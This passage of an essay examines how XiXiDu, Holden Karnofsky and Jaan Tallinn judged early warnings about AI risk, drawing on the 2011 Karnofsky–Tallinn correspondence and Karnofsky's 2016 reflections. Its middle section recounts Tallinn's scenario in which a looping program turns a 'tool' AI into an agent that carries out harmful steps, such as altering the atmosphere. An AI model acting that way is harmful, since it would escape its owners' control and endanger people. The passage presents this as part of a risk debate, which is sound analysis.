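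In September 2016 Karnofsky explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* how his views had changed (Karnofsky, 2016). He was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell's work and is now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes his earlier reasoning in detail.

Between 2007 and 2011, he treated the lack of endorsements from relevant experts as the most important fact about the Institute. He assumed that any important subject had experts, and that these experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to make. In 2011 he began to think that the difference between tools and agents was the missing counterargument. When he discussed it with friends in technical fields, they often found it intuitive. But people can find an idea intuitive even if it had never occurred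 to them before, so their reaction was weak evidence that it explained the experts' silence.

In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger or afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed it, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and found its message very similar to the Institute's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it received a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Friends told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He found the published criticisms unconvincing, and saw no AI researcher use his argument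 about tools.

After a conference on AI risk in early 2015, he concluded that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist. No established field was responsible for the question, so the experts whose judgment he had been waiting for had never considered it.

The two discoveries should have had different effects. Suppose he had started out thinking it 50% likely that experts had a strong counterargument. If he expected them to stay silent 80% of the time if they had one and 20% of the time if they didn't, their silence would have raised this to 80%. Learning that they would have stayed silent 80% of the time either way should only have taken him back to 50%. The reaction to *Superintelligence* was further evidence. If a strong counterargument had a 70% chance of appearing in print after such a widely discussed book, its absence should have lowered the figure to 23%. (These numbers are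 illustrative and not Karnofsky's.)

Other things also changed his mind. Progress in machine learning made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might find it hard to see how a program reached its conclusions. The Institute had become better run, and he had come to respect some of its supporters. He shared a house with Beckstead, who by then worked for Open Philanthropy, but he thought changes in his social circle had played a fairly minor part, which neither he nor his readers could easily check.

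Karnofsky did not think he had been unreasonable before. As he remembered it, he had understood the basic argument and changed his mind mainly because of new observations. He acknowledged, though, that others had educated themselves better with similar time and effort. He now planned to investigate strange but important-sounding ideas sooner, and to require less evidence before concluding that experts were ignoring an idea because they had never engaged with it. He was still unwilling to bet on ideas he had not investigated thoroughly.

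### Tallinn's reasons for giving

Some of the information that changed Karnofsky's mind had reached him in 2011. The Institute's staff had told him about Tallinn's search for a rebuttal, and he had said a conversation with Tallinn might sway him. The two spoke by phone on 10 May 2011, then exchanged emails for about six weeks and published them (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn told him at the outset that AI developers were not necessarily aware of the problem, and repeated this by email in June. Tallinn was a donor, so Karnofsky had reason to be cautious. But he could have checked this claim by asking several AI researchers what was wrong with the Institute's argument, without suggesting an answer.

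Tallinn had programmed computers for most of his life. He vouched for the staff as very intelligent and immersed in the problems of building safe AI, based on his dealings with them, but admitted that he knew little about their research. He thought their most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem, which he had first heard about from them. Because he put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more, he compared himself to someone with a terminal illness who would rather try an uncertain cure than do nothing.

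Karnofsky thought the work might be premature, like designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call and doubted the analogy of defusing a bomb. He said that there might be no bomb, or that the actions meant to defuse it might be the most likely to set it off.

In the emails, Karnofsky described a general AI that worked like Google Maps and sketched its code. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he hadn't considered, which suggests that his several days of looking for rebuttals had not been exhaustive. But he soon found a weakness in the design. Someone could add a short program that kept querying the tool for the best next step and carried out each answer. For example, it might query which data to send over the Internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a program would probably be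 easy to add, but thought a well-meaning owner would not add it and a greedy one would sooner use the tool to gain power.

Tallinn then tried to state exactly where they differed. As he understood it, Karnofsky was more than 99% sure that the first general AI would be a tool, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a different kind of AI. Karnofsky replied that this wasn't exactly his position but captured his main intuitions. Tallinn gave the combination less than 10% just because so many conditions had to hold at once, and probably less than 1% after considering other evidence.

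If three conditions are independent and equally likely, their combined probability is below 10% only if each has a probability below about 46%. Counting the conditions can't show that each is that unlikely. The Institute's own scenario also had many conditions, as Karnofsky had pointed out on the phone when he noted that its work would be relevant only if AI improved suddenly and did so by rewriting its own code.

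Neither man persuaded the other, but they did narrow the dispute. Karnofsky thought the remaining disagreement was mostly about how to handle uncertainty and how people would use such a system, and much less about computer science. If so, Tallinn's skill as a programmer helped him with only part of it. Tallinn thought the analysis unnecessary, because their different estimates for the tool scenario already explained why he valued the Institute's work and Karnofsky didn't.

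### How the three compare

| | XiXiDu | Karnofsky | Tallinn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant skill | Could follow the arguments but not judge their foundations | Experienced in assessing charities, but at first felt unqualified to judge AI | A lifelong programmer |
| Effort | Had read a lot of LessWrong, but not the debate with Hanson | Discussed the subject from 2007, tried harder from 2011 and began a formal investigation in 2014 | Spent several days seeking rebuttals and six weeks emailing Karnofsky |
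| Main outward sign | Better-known thinkers were not alarmed | No impressive endorsements or achievements | AI developers seemed unaware of the problem |
| Decision | Whether to give his own money | Whether to recommend the Institute to other donors | Whether to give his own money |
| Outcome | Donated, but kept asking for evidence | Advised against donating in 2012, but supported work on AI risk by 2016 | Donated |

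The three differed partly because they faced different decisions. XiXiDu and Tallinn risked only their own money, so each could act on a hunch. GiveWell's followers relied on it to vet charities, and many could not judge an argument about AI, so Karnofsky had good reason to demand signs they could recognise. By his own later account, he was wrong to treat the absence of those signs as evidence of a hidden flaw in the argument. He could have advised against donating without making that inference.

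Karnofsky and Tallinn had both noticed that specialists were silent, but Tallinn asked people for objections. Most readers can't spend several days doing this, though they can send specialists a few emails, which would fit into the two hours that the staged procedure allows for sampling an argument.

These three cases can't show how often any method gives the right answer. Even if we knew that all three people had judged correctly, three people tossing coins would all be right one time in eight. The cases are also a biased sample, because all three people took the warning seriously enough to write about it. Someone who looked at the Institute's website for ten minutes in 2010 and closed it probably left no record. To measure a method's accuracy, researchers would have to record many people's estimates for many warnings in advance, then wait to see which disasters happened.
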